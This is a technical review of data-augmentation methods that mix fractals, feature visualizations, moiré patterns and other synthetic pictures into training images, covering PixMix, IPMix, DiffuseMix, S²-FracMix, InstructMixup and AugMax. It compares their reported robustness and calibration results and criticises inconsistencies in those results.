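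In *Pre-training without Natural Images*, Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021) used this method to build FractalDB, a collection of fractals for training networks without photographs. For each of 1,000 classes, they drew two to eight rules with random numbers from −1 to 1, then varied the numbers to get 1,000 pictures of that class. Random numbers can give poor shapes, so they checked how much of the picture each fractal filled. *Pre-training for Action Recognition with Automatically Generated Fractal Datasets* (2024) shows examples of fractals that are too sparse or too dense.

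Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded finished fractals from DeviantArt because they considered generating diverse ones a substantial research project in itself. These pictures are in colour, and people designed and selected them to look interesting, whereas FractalDB's are black and white and went through little selection.

### The structural-complexity hypothesis

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that earlier augmentations make images different or more random, but seldom increase their structural complexity, meaning their degree of organisation. Pure noise has the longest possible description, because no pixel helps to predict another, but it has almost no organisation. Fractals have contours and junctions that are very unlikely to arise by chance, and people rely on such features to recognise scenes in line drawings. The fractal dimension, a popular measure of structural complexity, is roughly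 how fast detail increases as you zoom in.

To test the idea, they trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with different mixing sets. The table also includes their result for PixMix with altered copies only. All values are percentages, and calibration error is measured on corrupted images.

| Mixing set | Clean error | mCE | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualizations | 21.5 | 30.3 | 9.9 | 88.1 |
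| Fractal art and visualizations | 20.3 | 30.5 | 8.1 | 89.3 |
| Fractal art | 20.3 | 32.3 | 8.7 | 88.9 |
| FractalDB | 20.3 | 33.9 | 12.0 | 82.5 |
| None (altered copies only) | 19.9 | 34.1 | 15.5 | 86.5 |
| 300,000 ordinary photographs | 19.6 | 34.5 | 12.9 | 86.2 |
| Noise with the statistics of photographs | 20.7 | 36.1 | 15.9 | 85.8 |
| Dead leaves (overlapping random squares) | 21.3 | 36.2 | 15.8 | 81.8 |
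| StyleGAN textures | 20.4 | 37.3 | 14.9 | 83.7 |

The StyleGAN textures come from an image generator with random weights.

Four of the eight sets give a higher mCE than no mixing set at all, probably because half of the mixing rounds draw on the set, so unhelpful pictures replace altered copies, which do help. FractalDB's advantage of 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful, and when Matsuo and colleagues repeated the FractalDB experiment for MoireDB, they got an mCE of 35.0. Only the fractal art and the visualizations clearly add corruption robustness. The art adds little, with a gain of 1.8 points in the original experiment and 0.8 using the 33.3 that Matsuo and colleagues measured.

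The hypothesis explains why fractal art and visualizations do better than squares and statistical noise. It also fits the calibration results, where the same two sources do much better than all the others. But it does not explain why visualizations lower mCE more than fractal art does, since nothing suggests that they are more complex. Nor does it explain why photographs, which are also full of contours and junctions, add nothing to corruption robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report the fractal dimension or any other measure of complexity for any set, so the ranking supports their hypothesis only indirectly.

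FractalDB is the hardest case to explain, because all its pictures are fractals. Hendrycks and colleagues point to its lack of colour and weak curation. Its black backgrounds may also matter. Kataoka and colleagues got their best results with fractals that filled about 10% of the picture, and their random search found none that filled more than 30%. Pure black areas erase the photograph in multiplicative rounds, and about 39% of training images go through at least one such round with a mixing-set picture. But FractalDB gives the same clean error as the default set, which counts against this explanation, since the network evidently learned despite the damage. Training with the same fractals on coloured or grey backgrounds would test whether the black backgrounds matter.

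### Do visualizations pass on knowledge from other networks?

Visualizations come from networks trained on photographs, so mixing them in could transfer some of what those networks learned, an effect called knowledge distillation. The structure of the pictures would then matter less. To check this, Hendrycks and colleagues ran a test on ImageNet using only visualizations from a ResNet with the same architecture and training data as the new classifier.

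| Mixing set, ImageNet | Clean error | mCE | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Calibration error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal art | 22.0 | 68.2 | 47.4 | 7.2 |
| ResNet visualizations | 22.1 | 64.3 | 45.3 | 7.1 |
| Fractal art and visualizations | 22.6 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 6.3 |

The ResNet visualizations gave the lowest mCE, so the gain does not depend on using visualizations from a different or better network. The check is less conclusive for CIFAR, where the visualizations come from networks trained on ImageNet photographs that the new classifier never sees. Still, 300,000 real photographs did not lower mCE on CIFAR-100, so indirect exposure to photographs is unlikely to explain the gain.

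In the table, adding fractals to the visualizations raises mCE by 1.5 points, but improves calibration and lowers error on the unfamiliar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the fractals, because the combined set also uses visualizations from other architectures.

### MoireDB: interference fringes instead of art

Moiré fringes are the wavy bands that appear when two regular patterns overlap, for example when a camera films a striped shirt. Matsuo and colleagues proposed mixing in pictures of them in February 2025. Their program draws concentric rings whose brightness varies as a cosine of the distance from a random centre. It averages one to three of these ring patterns, with different centres and spacings, and the overlaps produce the fringes. The researchers generated 14,230 pictures, the same number as in the fractal collection, and left the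 rest of PixMix unchanged.

On CIFAR-10-C, MoireDB scored an mCE of 9.4, against 9.5 for visualizations and 10.8 for fractal art. On CIFAR-100-C, it scored 30.9, against 30.3 and 33.3. According to its abstract, MoireDB outperforms both earlier sources, but these scores support that only for fractal art. Compared with visualizations, it is slightly better on CIFAR-10-C and worse on CIFAR-100-C, which is at best a tie. The default set, which combines the two earlier sources, scored 9.5 and 30.5 in the original experiments.

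The averages hide large differences between corruptions. These are errors in percent on CIFAR-100-C:

| Mixing set | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Glass blur | Pixelation | JPEG | Fog | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal art | 43.4 | 36.7 | 60.4 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 26.9 | 33.3 |
| Visualizations | 31.2 | 28.6 | 45.8 | 33.7 | 34.4 | 27.1 | 30.3 |
| FractalDB | 52.0 | 43.9 | 64.1 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 22.1 | 35.0 |
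| MoireDB | 38.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 28.0 | 41.5 | 28.2 | 30.9 |

MoireDB is clearly best on glass blur and pixelation, but it is 7 points worse than visualizations on both Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. FractalDB, the weakest set overall, is by far the best in fog. A developer who knows which corruptions to expect can therefore gain more from choosing a set to match them than the averages suggest.

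Gaussian noise, shot noise and glass blur account for most of the differences between the sets. On the other twelve corruptions, all four sets average between 29% and 30.5%. These three corruptions account for almost four-fifths of the 3-point overall gap between fractal art and visualizations. All three disturb fine detail, so the visualizations may lead on CIFAR more because of their fine texture than because of complexity in general.

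MoireDB's results on adversarial images are inconsistent. Matsuo and colleagues first reported an error of 84.2% on CIFAR-10, worse than both fractal art (82.0%) and visualizations (78.6%). Their follow-up paper reports an accuracy equivalent to an error of 77.1%, better than either, while the figures for the other sets are unchanged. The first paper tested only corruptions and adversarial images, so its results are not evidence that fringes match fractal art on calibration or anomaly detection.

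### Simpler formulas do as well

In the follow-up *MoireMix* (2026), Matsuo, Fukuhara and colleagues generate a new fringe picture for every training image and discard it after use. They compared several kinds of mixing picture by training a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Mixing pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Clean images | Seconds to draw one |
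|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PixMix | 34.4 | 15.3 | 69.2 | – |
| Perlin noise | 54.9 | 20.6 | 72.6 | 0.0592 |
| Dead leaves | 53.8 | 23.5 | 74.4 | 0.0050 |
| Visualizations | 53.7 | 25.7 | 75.6 | – |
| Moiré fringes | 50.5 | 23.1 | 73.1 | 0.0026 |
| Plain stripes | 50.4 | 23.0 | 73.4 | 0.0009 |
| Coloured wave patterns | 48.6 | 24.0 | 74.2 | 0.0172 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the structural-complexity hypothesis. Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that looks like clouds, gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images. Dead leaves, which worsened results on CIFAR-100, did as well as the visualizations here. Perlin noise consists mainly of low frequencies, so its result does not fit an explanation based on fine texture either. The best mixing picture may depend on the network and the image size. The table also lacks a row for PixMix with altered copies only. On CIFAR-100 those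 copies gave about four-fifths of the improvement, and if they matter as much for the transformer, the choice of picture explains only a small part of the 14 to 20 points gained.

Interference doesn't seem to be what makes moiré pictures useful, either. Plain stripes, which have no interference, did as well as moiré fringes on ImageNet-C. In a shorter experiment with a smaller transformer, Matsuo and colleagues used a single set of rings, which also has no interference, and got 33.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 32.7% for their standard setting of up to three overlapping sets. They had chosen moiré patterns for their link with optical illusions, on the theory that illusory pictures make networks more robust, but the results with stripes and single rings don't support that theory.

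Huang and colleagues found even smaller differences when they tried six mixing sets in IPMix, their variant of PixMix. On CIFAR-100-C the mCE ranged only from 28.4 to 29.2, with 29.1 for dead leaves, 29.0 for FractalDB and 28.8 for the default PixMix set. A likely reason is that IPMix can also combine two pictures by choosing each pixel at random from one or the other, which produces a grainy texture whatever the mixing picture looks like. When IPMix used only addition and multiplication, as PixMix does, its mCE rose to 31. Calibration depended more on the set, with errors ranging from 2.8 for their own fractals to 5.4 for FractalDB.

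Pictures drawn from formulas can also resemble the test corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar includes Perlin noise, concentric sine waves and single-frequency patterns. Anyone who mixes Perlin noise, moiré rings or stripes into the training images should leave out the matching corruptions before reporting an ImageNet-C-bar score.

### Copyright, cost and supply

Copyright is the strongest practical reason to replace the default set. Individual artists own the rights to the DeviantArt pictures, and Matsuo and colleagues note that the licensing is often unclear. They also advise against commercial use of the visualizations, because these come from networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs have their own restrictions. They are proposing an alternative set, however, and courts may disagree with them. A developer who trains on ImageNet faces its restrictions whichever pictures are mixed in, so replacing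 the set helps most when the developer already owns the rights to the training photographs.

Huang and colleagues generated many of their fractals by formula, including 3,000 from iterated function systems with random colours and backgrounds. But their set of 13,000 pictures still includes fractals from DeviantArt, as well as 4,000 feature pictures.

Each new visualization requires a trained network and a separate optimisation, but the existing 4,700 can simply be downloaded. Visualizations can also be left out. In *ColMix*, a method for detecting objects in aerial photographs, Ly, Jorgenson and colleagues (2023) mixed in fractals alone, without visualizations or altered copies, and chose this version by experiment. On corrupted pictures of aircraft, one detector's average precision rose from 45.9 to 56.3. The method also pastes extra objects into the training images, so the gain cannot be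 attributed to fractals alone.

Even the slow formulas take little processor time by comparison. At 0.0592 seconds per picture, drawing fresh Perlin noise for every ImageNet photograph takes about 21 hours of processor time per epoch. Drawing 14,230 pictures once and reusing them takes 14 minutes. It is an open question whether a fixed set of Perlin noise works as well as a constantly changing one, but PixMix already reuses its default pictures heavily. In 100 epochs on CIFAR's 50,000 training images, each picture goes into about 160 training images.

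Limited supply is the weakest of the three reasons. On CIFAR-100, 4,700 visualizations gave a lower mCE than 14,230 fractals or 300,000 photographs, so the kind of picture evidently matters more than the number. *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training* (2025) describes a practically unlimited source for anyone who needs more fractals. The usual formula for the Mandelbrot set repeatedly squares a number and adds a constant, and the picture shows how soon the result grows out of bounds at each point. "Neural fractals" replace this formula with a small, randomly weighted neural network, and every new set of weights gives a new pattern. The paper proposes them for pre-training, so their value for mixing still needs to be tested.

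## Later methods that change where the fractals go

When PixMix mixes in a fractal, the fractal covers the whole photograph. Four later methods place the fractals differently. IPMix often limits them to small patches. DiffuseMix lays a faint fractal over a photograph that a generative model has partly edited. S²-FracMix blends fractals into patches cut from eye-catching parts of the picture, and InstructMixup does the same after editing the patches with a generative model. A fifth method, LayerMix (2025), also mixes fractals into training images, but the comparison tables for the two 2026 methods have no scores for it.

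| Method | Date | Main aim | Where the rivals' scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPMix | 2023 | robustness without loss of clean accuracy | new training runs under shared settings |
| DiffuseMix | 2024 | clean accuracy | mostly earlier papers |
| S²-FracMix | June 2026 | clean accuracy | mostly earlier papers |
| InstructMixup | July 2026 | clean accuracy | mostly earlier papers in the main tables |

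The last column matters because scores from earlier papers often belong to other networks or longer training runs.

### IPMix: patches of several sizes

Huang and colleagues had two reasons for departing from PixMix. PixMix mixes at only one scale, that of the whole image, and they found that simple ways of combining two pictures limited the benefit. IPMix therefore varies both the area and the mixing rule, within AugMix's layout of parallel chains:

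1. Make three copies of the photograph and draw random weights for them that sum to one.
2. For each copy, choose at random between ordinary alterations and mixing.
3. For alterations, apply one to three operations in a row.
4. For mixing, run one to three rounds. Each round picks a partner (the fractal or an altered copy of the photograph, with equal probability), an area and a mixing rule.
5. Average the three copies, then blend the result with the original photograph in a random proportion.

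On CIFAR, the patch is 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels across, with 32 covering the whole image. It can be a square or a long, thin "scar". The mixing rules are PixMix's addition and multiplication, plus two that choose at random between the two pictures, one for each pixel and the other for each colour value of each pixel. Mixing never changes the image's label.

IPMix puts fractals into more images than PixMix does, but more faintly. If all choices are equally likely, half of the chains do no mixing and the rest have no fractal with probability (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8)/3 = 0.29, so 65% of chains have no fractal. All three chains lack one in 0.65³, or 27%, of images, so 73% of images contain a fractal, compared with 61% for PixMix. But each chain contributes on average only a sixth of the final picture, and most of the patches are small. On ImageNet, the largest patch short of the full image is a 64-pixel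 square, which covers 8% of a 224-pixel picture.

Huang and colleagues evidently trained the rival methods themselves, since they list settings for each one and their CIFAR tables give the spread over three random seeds. All figures below are percentages, and lower is better. Each CIFAR row is an average over four networks.

| Test | PixMix | IPMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean error | 20.1 | 19.2 |
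| CIFAR-100-C, mCE | 30.3 | 28.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, mCE | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, clean error | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet-C, mCE | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet-C-bar, error | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet-R, error | 59.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet-P, flip rate | 50.8 | 48.5 |

IPMix leads PixMix by about two points on the standard corruptions, and the lead holds on all four CIFAR networks. But PixMix stays slightly ahead on ImageNet-C-bar, the set of unfamiliar corruptions, so part of IPMix's advantage on ImageNet may be specific to the 15 standard corruptions. Huang and colleagues state that their operations do not overlap with those 15, but one operation they name, brightness, is among them.

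Retraining also changed the AugMix and PixMix scores on the Wide ResNet 40-4. AugMix had an mCE of 33.3, compared with 35.4 in the PixMix paper, and PixMix had 31.1, compared with 30.5. PixMix's lead over AugMix thus shrank from 4.9 points to 2.2, which is about the size of the gains over PixMix reported for later methods.

The patches explain much, but not all, of IPMix's lead. Without them, its mCE rises from 28.6 to 30.0 on CIFAR-100 and from 63.0 to 65.1 on ImageNet, where it then nearly matches PixMix. The mixing rules matter at least as much on CIFAR-100. With patches but only addition and multiplication, IPMix does practically no better than PixMix, so moving the fractals into patches does little unless the mixing rule also changes.

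The parallel chains mainly help calibration. When Huang and colleagues applied all the steps to a single copy in sequence, a ResNeXt-29 network had a slightly lower mCE (27.4 against 28.1), but its calibration error rose from 3.8 to 13.5.

IPMix's largest advantage over PixMix is on a small vision transformer, which Huang and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-100:

| Training method | Clean error | mCE |
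|---|---|---|
| Cropping and mirroring only | 40.1 | 56.3 |
| PixMix | 48.7 | 54.3 |
| AugMix | 35.3 | 42.4 |
| IPMix | 32.6 | 39.6 |

PixMix made this network much worse on clean images and barely helped on corrupted ones. On ImageNet, PixMix had improved a vision transformer on both. The difference is probably due to the amount of data, since CIFAR-100 is far smaller than ImageNet and transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks. AugMix and IPMix blend the original photograph back in at the end, which may keep the task learnable. For a small transformer trained on a small dataset, either looks like a safer first choice than PixMix.

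### DiffuseMix: a fractal over a half-edited photograph

Diffusion models can produce new training pictures, but a classifier trained directly on them may do worse than one trained on photographs alone, because generated pictures can drift away from the real data. Islam, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseMix*, proposed keeping half of each photograph:

1. Pick a style at random, such as "sunset", "mosaic" or "snowy", and let the image-editing model InstructPix2Pix apply it to the photograph.
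2. Join one half of the original to the opposite half of the edited version, with either a vertical or a horizontal split.
3. Blend in one of 100 fractals: final picture = 0.2 × fractal + 0.8 × joined picture.

The fractal is there to stop the network from overfitting to the generated content. Islam and colleagues wanted it mainly to raise accuracy, whereas the PixMix paper was about safety measures. It turns out to be a minor ingredient. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, a ResNet-50 had these accuracies:

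| Training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 85.52% |
| Photographs with fractals | 86.73% |
| Edited pictures | 87.63% |
| Edited pictures with fractals | 89.42% |
| Joined halves | 90.59% |
| Joined halves with fractals | 91.26% |

Joining the halves adds 5.1 points, and the fractals add another 0.7. The fractal also has to be faint. On a flower dataset, accuracy was 81.30% with a fractal weight of 0.2 but only 78.97% with 0.5, hardly better than the 78.73% without any of DiffuseMix's steps.

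DiffuseMix reports 82.50% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 79.70% for PixMix. The PixMix figure is its original clean error of 20.3% converted to accuracy. It comes from a Wide ResNet 40-4 trained for 100 epochs, while DiffuseMix trained a PreActResNet-18 for 300, so the 2.8-point gap cannot be attributed to the augmentation. On ImageNet, DiffuseMix reports 78.64% against PixMix's 77.40%. Both results use ResNet-50, but PixMix's comes from further training of an already trained network and DiffuseMix's from a separate 100-epoch recipe.

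DiffuseMix has a corruption error of 28.5 on CIFAR-100, two points lower than PixMix's 30.5, but two other details complicate the comparison. DiffuseMix trains with AugMix's consistency loss, which lowers corruption error by itself, and its "snowy" edits resemble the snow corruption in the test set. A fair test would add the same loss to PixMix and drop the snowy style from DiffuseMix.

### S²-FracMix: fractals in salient patches

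*S²-FracMix* argues that fractals spread over a whole image disrupt the object and shift the training data away from real photographs. It therefore uses saliency, a measure of how much each part of a picture stands out, to decide where the fractals go. The steps for one photograph are:

1. Compute a saliency map with the spectral residual method, a quick calculation that finds departures from a picture's regular frequency pattern.
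2. Cut two patches at random positions, one half and one quarter of the image's height and width.
3. Rescale the saliency values in each patch to run from 0 to 1 and draw a threshold t between 0.5 and 1. Keep the patch if the share of its pixels above t is at least 1 − t.
4. Blend a random fractal into each patch that passes: new patch = 0.20 × fractal + 0.80 × patch.
5. Rotate the salient pixels by up to 30 degrees and blur the others.
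6. Enlarge each patch to the size of the full image, average the patches, and blend them with the photograph: final image = α × photograph + (1 − α) × average patch, where α is random between 0 and 1.

With t = 0.8, for example, at least a fifth of the patch must have a saliency above 0.8. If both patches fail, the published algorithm divides by zero, so an implementation should return the unchanged photograph instead.

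These steps place the fractals less precisely than the description suggests. Step 3 rescales saliency within each patch, so a patch of plain sky can pass if its faint differences happen to be spread evenly. Step 6 then stretches the patch over the whole frame, so the fractal also reaches the background, though blurred. The fractal makes up 20% of a layer that on average makes up half of the final image, so its average share of the image is 10%.

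The paper supports the method with an approximation of the training loss. It treats the fractal as a small random disturbance to an image that is already rotated and blurred. The average loss is then roughly

loss on the rotated and blurred image + (λ²/6) × C

where λ is the fractal's weight and C measures how sharply the loss curves in the directions in which fractals disturb the image. Minimising this sum encourages a network whose loss changes little when such patterns appear. The weight enters as a square, so raising it from 0.20 to 0.50 multiplies the second term by 6.25. On CIFAR-100 that change lowered accuracy from 82.74% to 82.22%. But the formula also applies to a fractal over the whole image, with a different C, so the case for salient patches depends on experiments.

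The direct test of fractal position, on Stanford Cars, gave 92.78% accuracy with fractals in the patches and 92.27% with fractals over the whole image. The difference is about 41 of the 8,041 test photographs, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs, so chance could explain it. A variant that kept the patches but rotated and blurred every pixel equally did worse than both, at 91.87%. Treating salient pixels differently from the rest may therefore matter more than where the fractals go.

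S²-FracMix also reports 86.73% on Stanford Cars for PixMix, which would put its own method six points ahead. The DiffuseMix table above gives the same figure for photographs with a plain fractal overlay. That overlay has none of PixMix's repeated rounds, altered copies or multiplicative mixing, so the figure is evidently not a PixMix result.

The number of fractals hardly affects accuracy. On Stanford Cars, accuracy was 90.54% with 100 or 200 fractals, 90.55% with 300 and 90.56% with 400 or 500. The difference between the highest and lowest is about two test photographs. Anyone who wants to avoid copyrighted art can therefore use only 100 images, which are easy to license or to generate from a formula, as Matsuo and colleagues did for MoireDB.

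Most of the headline results come from the full method, which chooses at random for each training image between the steps above and three older methods, Mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix. ResizeMix shrinks one photograph and pastes it onto another. If the four options are equally likely, at most a quarter of the training images contain a fractal. The three older methods also blend labels, so the full method is not label-preserving, although the paper's title describes it that way.

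On CIFAR-100 the package matters a great deal. These are accuracies in percent, and AdAutoMix, a method that learns how to mix pairs of photographs, is the strongest rival:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdAutoMix | 82.32 | 84.22 |
| S²-FracMix steps only | 81.73 | 82.22 |
| S²-FracMix with the three older methods | 82.74 | 84.91 |

The fractal steps alone perform worse than AdAutoMix on both networks. In seven other comparisons, on larger datasets or newer networks, the paper reports that the fractal steps alone outperform AdAutoMix. The AdAutoMix scores come from the AdAutoMix paper.

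Gains are small when the starting network is already strong. Fine-tuning DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images, gave these accuracies:

| Augmentation | Birds (CUB-200) | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.64% | 88.30% |
| Mixup | 89.01% | 88.32% |
| CutMix | 88.59% | 88.53% |
| S²-FracMix | 88.97% | 88.68% |

S²-FracMix improves on no augmentation by less than 0.4 points in two of the paper's four fine-tuning tests. Mixup scores higher on birds, contrary to the paper's claim that S²-FracMix is best in all four. The other two tests used a CLIP ResNet-50, which gained about 2.5 points on each dataset.

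### Does S²-FracMix beat PixMix on all five safety measures?

S²-FracMix claims the best score on every measure used in the PixMix paper. Its table and the one for DiffuseMix give these percentages for CIFAR-100. Lower is better for every measure except AUROC.

| Measure | PixMix | DiffuseMix | S²-FracMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted images | 30.5 | 28.5 | 27.8 |
| Flip rate | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
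| Error on adversarial images | 92.9 | 90.2 | 89.2 |
| Calibration error | 8.1 | 7.7 | 7.12 |
| AUROC for anomalies | 89.3 | 88.3 | 90.4 |

The PixMix column repeats the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, so neither later method was compared with a retrained PixMix. As printed, the table supports the claim, but another table in the same paper contradicts the first row. In that other table, a ResNet-18 trained with S²-FracMix has 53.84% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, or 46.2% error. The paper does not explain the gap of more than 18 points between the two tables.

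A difference in how the two tables measure error is an unlikely explanation, because CutMix has similar error in both, 53.3% in one and 51.5% in the other. The choice of network is also an unlikely explanation. When Huang and colleagues trained four networks with PixMix, error on the same test set ranged only from 28.3% to 31.4%. Their ResNet-18 had 31.4% error with PixMix and 35.0% with AugMix. If 46.2% is the correct figure for S²-FracMix, its error is much higher than both.

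The higher error is also more plausible because S²-FracMix relies heavily on Mixup and CutMix, which left that ResNet-18 with errors of 45.5% and 50.8%. Until someone trains S²-FracMix and PixMix side by side, the 27.8% is not a sound reason to prefer S²-FracMix for corrupted images. That test should also leave out the blur in step 5, because four of the 15 test corruptions are blurs.

S²-FracMix reports an error of 19.8% on clean images and describes it as 2.8% lower than PixMix's 22.6%. But 22.6% is PixMix's error on ImageNet, where S²-FracMix's own ResNet-50 has an error of 21.5%, so the 19.8% appears to be a CIFAR-100 result. PixMix's error on CIFAR-100 was 20.3%, which reduces the difference to 0.5 percentage points.

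### InstructMixup: generative edits before the fractal

S²-FracMix can rotate, blur and cover what is already in a photograph, but it can't give a bird new plumage or a car different lighting. *InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) extends it to make such changes. A generative model edits each salient patch before the fractal is added, and a separate trained classifier rejects any edit that no longer looks like the right class. The rest of the method, including the fractal weight of 0.20 and the random choice among older methods, stays the same.

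The program makes all the edits before training and looks them up later, which is hard to combine with random patch positions. A 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR image has 289 possible positions for the larger patch and 625 for the smaller one, which makes about 46 million patches across 50,000 training images. Implementers would probably have to choose a few positions per photograph in advance.

Islam and colleagues also correct the loss approximation. The S²-FracMix version assumes that fractal pixel values average zero, which is impossible for ordinary pictures with brightness between 0 and 1. The new version separates out the average fractal and treats only the deviations from it as random disturbance.

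In the main table, InstructMixup's reported improvement over S²-FracMix is exactly 0.20 points in 18 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, and exactly 0.30 in the other two. The networks range from small convolutional networks to large transformers. Separate training runs would normally give more varied differences, especially as the table lists spreads of 0.03 to 0.10 points for each score. In the fine-tuning tests with CLIP and DINOv2, InstructMixup's four accuracies are identical to those the earlier paper reported for S²-FracMix. These figures need independent replication before they can count as evidence that the generative edits help.

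The robustness results are also inconclusive. A column labelled ImageNet-C covers only Gaussian noise and random replacement of pixels. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 has an error of 29.1% under that noise, only about six points above its error on clean photographs, so this test is much milder than the standard 15 corruptions. PixMix has an error of 26.0% and InstructMixup 23.6%.

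## How AugMax chooses mixing weights adversarially

AugMax mixes AugMix's chains of altered copies and uses no fractals. For each training photograph, it searches for blending weights that raise the classifier's loss, whereas PixMix and the methods that followed it draw their weights at random or fix them in advance.

Wang and colleagues describe AugMax as combining diversity with hardness. AugMix's random operations produce diverse images, but many of the blends are easy for a network that has already trained for a while. Adversarial training makes images hard by computing the change that the current network handles worst, but it keeps producing the same kind of change. AugMax keeps the operations random and chooses only the mixing weights adversarially.

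A later argument supports choosing operations at random. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) measures the diversity of an augmentation method by its entropy, −Σ P(T) log P(T), where P(T) is the probability of choosing operation T. Entropy is highest when all operations are equally likely, so any method that favours high-loss operations must have lower entropy. With nine operations, for example, equal probabilities give an entropy of 2.20 (using natural logarithms). If one operation has half the probability and the other eight share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.73. AugMax avoids this reduction because it draws its operations independently of the classifier. However, entropy measures only variety, so a method with useless operations could still score well.

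### The objective

The method needs these symbols:

- x is a training photograph and y its correct label.
- f(x; θ) is the network's set of predicted probabilities for x, and θ stands for all the network's parameters.
- x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the altered copies from three random chains.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the copies' weights, which are not negative and sum to one.
- m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the altered copies in the finished picture. The original has the share 1 − m.
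- L is the classification loss, L_c the consistency loss and λ the weight of the consistency loss.

The finished picture is the same kind of blend as in AugMix:

g(x; m, w) = (1 − m)x + m(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

AugMax looks for the values m* and w* that make the classification loss on this blend as large as possible:

(m*, w*) = argmax L(f(g(x; m, w); θ), y)

Call the resulting picture x*. Training then adjusts θ to minimise the average, over all photographs, of

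½ [L(f(x*; θ), y) + L(f(x; θ), y)] + λ L_c(x, x*)

Such objectives are called min-max because the search pushes the loss up while training pushes it down. The search ignores the consistency loss, which training also reduces. Unlike AugMix's loss, the formula also trains the network to label the altered picture correctly.

AugMix can produce every picture that AugMax produces, because its random weights cover the same range. AugMax only changes how often each blend occurs. It also searches over far fewer variables than ordinary adversarial training. An attack on the pixels of a 32-by-32 colour image can change 3,072 values, but AugMax adjusts only m and three weights that must sum to one, which leaves three independent choices.

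### The search for one photograph

Wang and colleagues approximate the maximum with a short run of gradient ascent:

1. Make the three altered copies with random chains of operations, and keep them fixed from here on.
2. Draw a random m between 0 and 1, and a random number p for each chain.
3. Turn the three p values into weights with the softmax function, which divides e^p for each chain by the sum of e^p over all chains.
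4. Blend the picture and compute how the loss would change with m and with each p.
5. Add 0.1 to each of these numbers if raising it would increase the loss, and subtract 0.1 if it would lower the loss. Clip m to between 0 and 1.
6. Recompute the weights and blend again. Stop if the network now mislabels the picture, or if the limit on the number of steps has been reached. Otherwise go back to step 4.

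The softmax lets each p take any value while the weights stay positive and sum to one. Step 5 uses only the sign of each gradient, so every number changes by the same amount, regardless of how sensitive the loss is to it.

The search doesn't need gradients through operations such as posterizing, which have no useful gradient, because the copies are finished before it begins. The program computes how the loss changes with each pixel of the blend. To find the effect of a copy's weight, it multiplies these pixel gradients by the copy's pixel values, adds up the products and multiplies the sum by m. A chain's p rises if its copy has a larger effect than the weighted average of all three, so in every step at least one chain's p rises and at least one falls, unless all three effects are equal.

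Suppose the photograph shows a dog. The copies are a rotated one, a sheared one and a solarized one, the p values start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and m starts at 0.45. If the network finds the solarized copy hardest, the search might run like this:

| Step | p values | Weights | m | Solarized copy's share of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 28%, 38%, 34% | 0.45 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 26%, 35%, 39% | 0.55 | 21% |
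| 2 | 0.0, 0.3, 0.6 | 24%, 32%, 44% | 0.65 | 28% |
| 3 | −0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 22%, 30%, 49% | 0.75 | 36% |

If the network classifies the last picture as a cat, the search stops and training uses that picture with the label "dog". The original photograph's share has fallen from 55% to 25%, and the solarized copy's share has more than doubled, but all four pictures are still in the mix.

### Why the attack stays mild

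The small steps limit how far the weights can move. If the p values start between 0 and 1, the most lopsided start has one chain at 1 and the others at 0. Five steps can raise the leading chain to 1.5 and lower the others to −0.5, which gives the leading chain e²/(e² + 2), or 79%, of the weight. Ten steps can move them to 2 and −1, which raises its weight to 91%.

AugMix's random weights are often more extreme than that. Under its default setting, the chance that some chain gets more than 79% of the weight is 3 × 0.21², or about 14%. AugMax's pictures are therefore hard for some reason other than one copy dominating the mix. Its weights also start closer together than AugMix's, between 16% and 58% for each chain, so any comparison of the two methods reflects the different starting distribution as well as the added search.

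The search has more freedom with m. Five upward steps add 0.5, so m ends between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.875 if no search stops early. In AugMix, the average share of the altered copies is 0.5. Ten upward steps always bring m to 1, which removes the original photograph from the blend. Much of the added difficulty probably comes from this shift away from the original, and testing AugMix with larger random values of m would help show how much.

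A complete search for the weights that maximize the loss would tend to choose one heavily altered copy and discard the averaging that limits AugMix's damage to the picture. When a classifier's loss is a convex function of the picture, as with a linear classifier, the highest loss always lies at a corner of the permitted range, where either one chain has all the weight or the photograph is unaltered. Deep networks are not convex, but they often behave similarly over a small range.

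Stopping each search once the network mislabels the picture makes the attack milder still and adapts its difficulty to the network. An untrained network with 100 classes mislabels about 99% of pictures, so nearly every search ends after one step and the blends stay close to random. As the network improves, more searches run longer. The program checks the label only after moving the weights, so every picture gets at least one step, even if the network already mislabelled the random blend.

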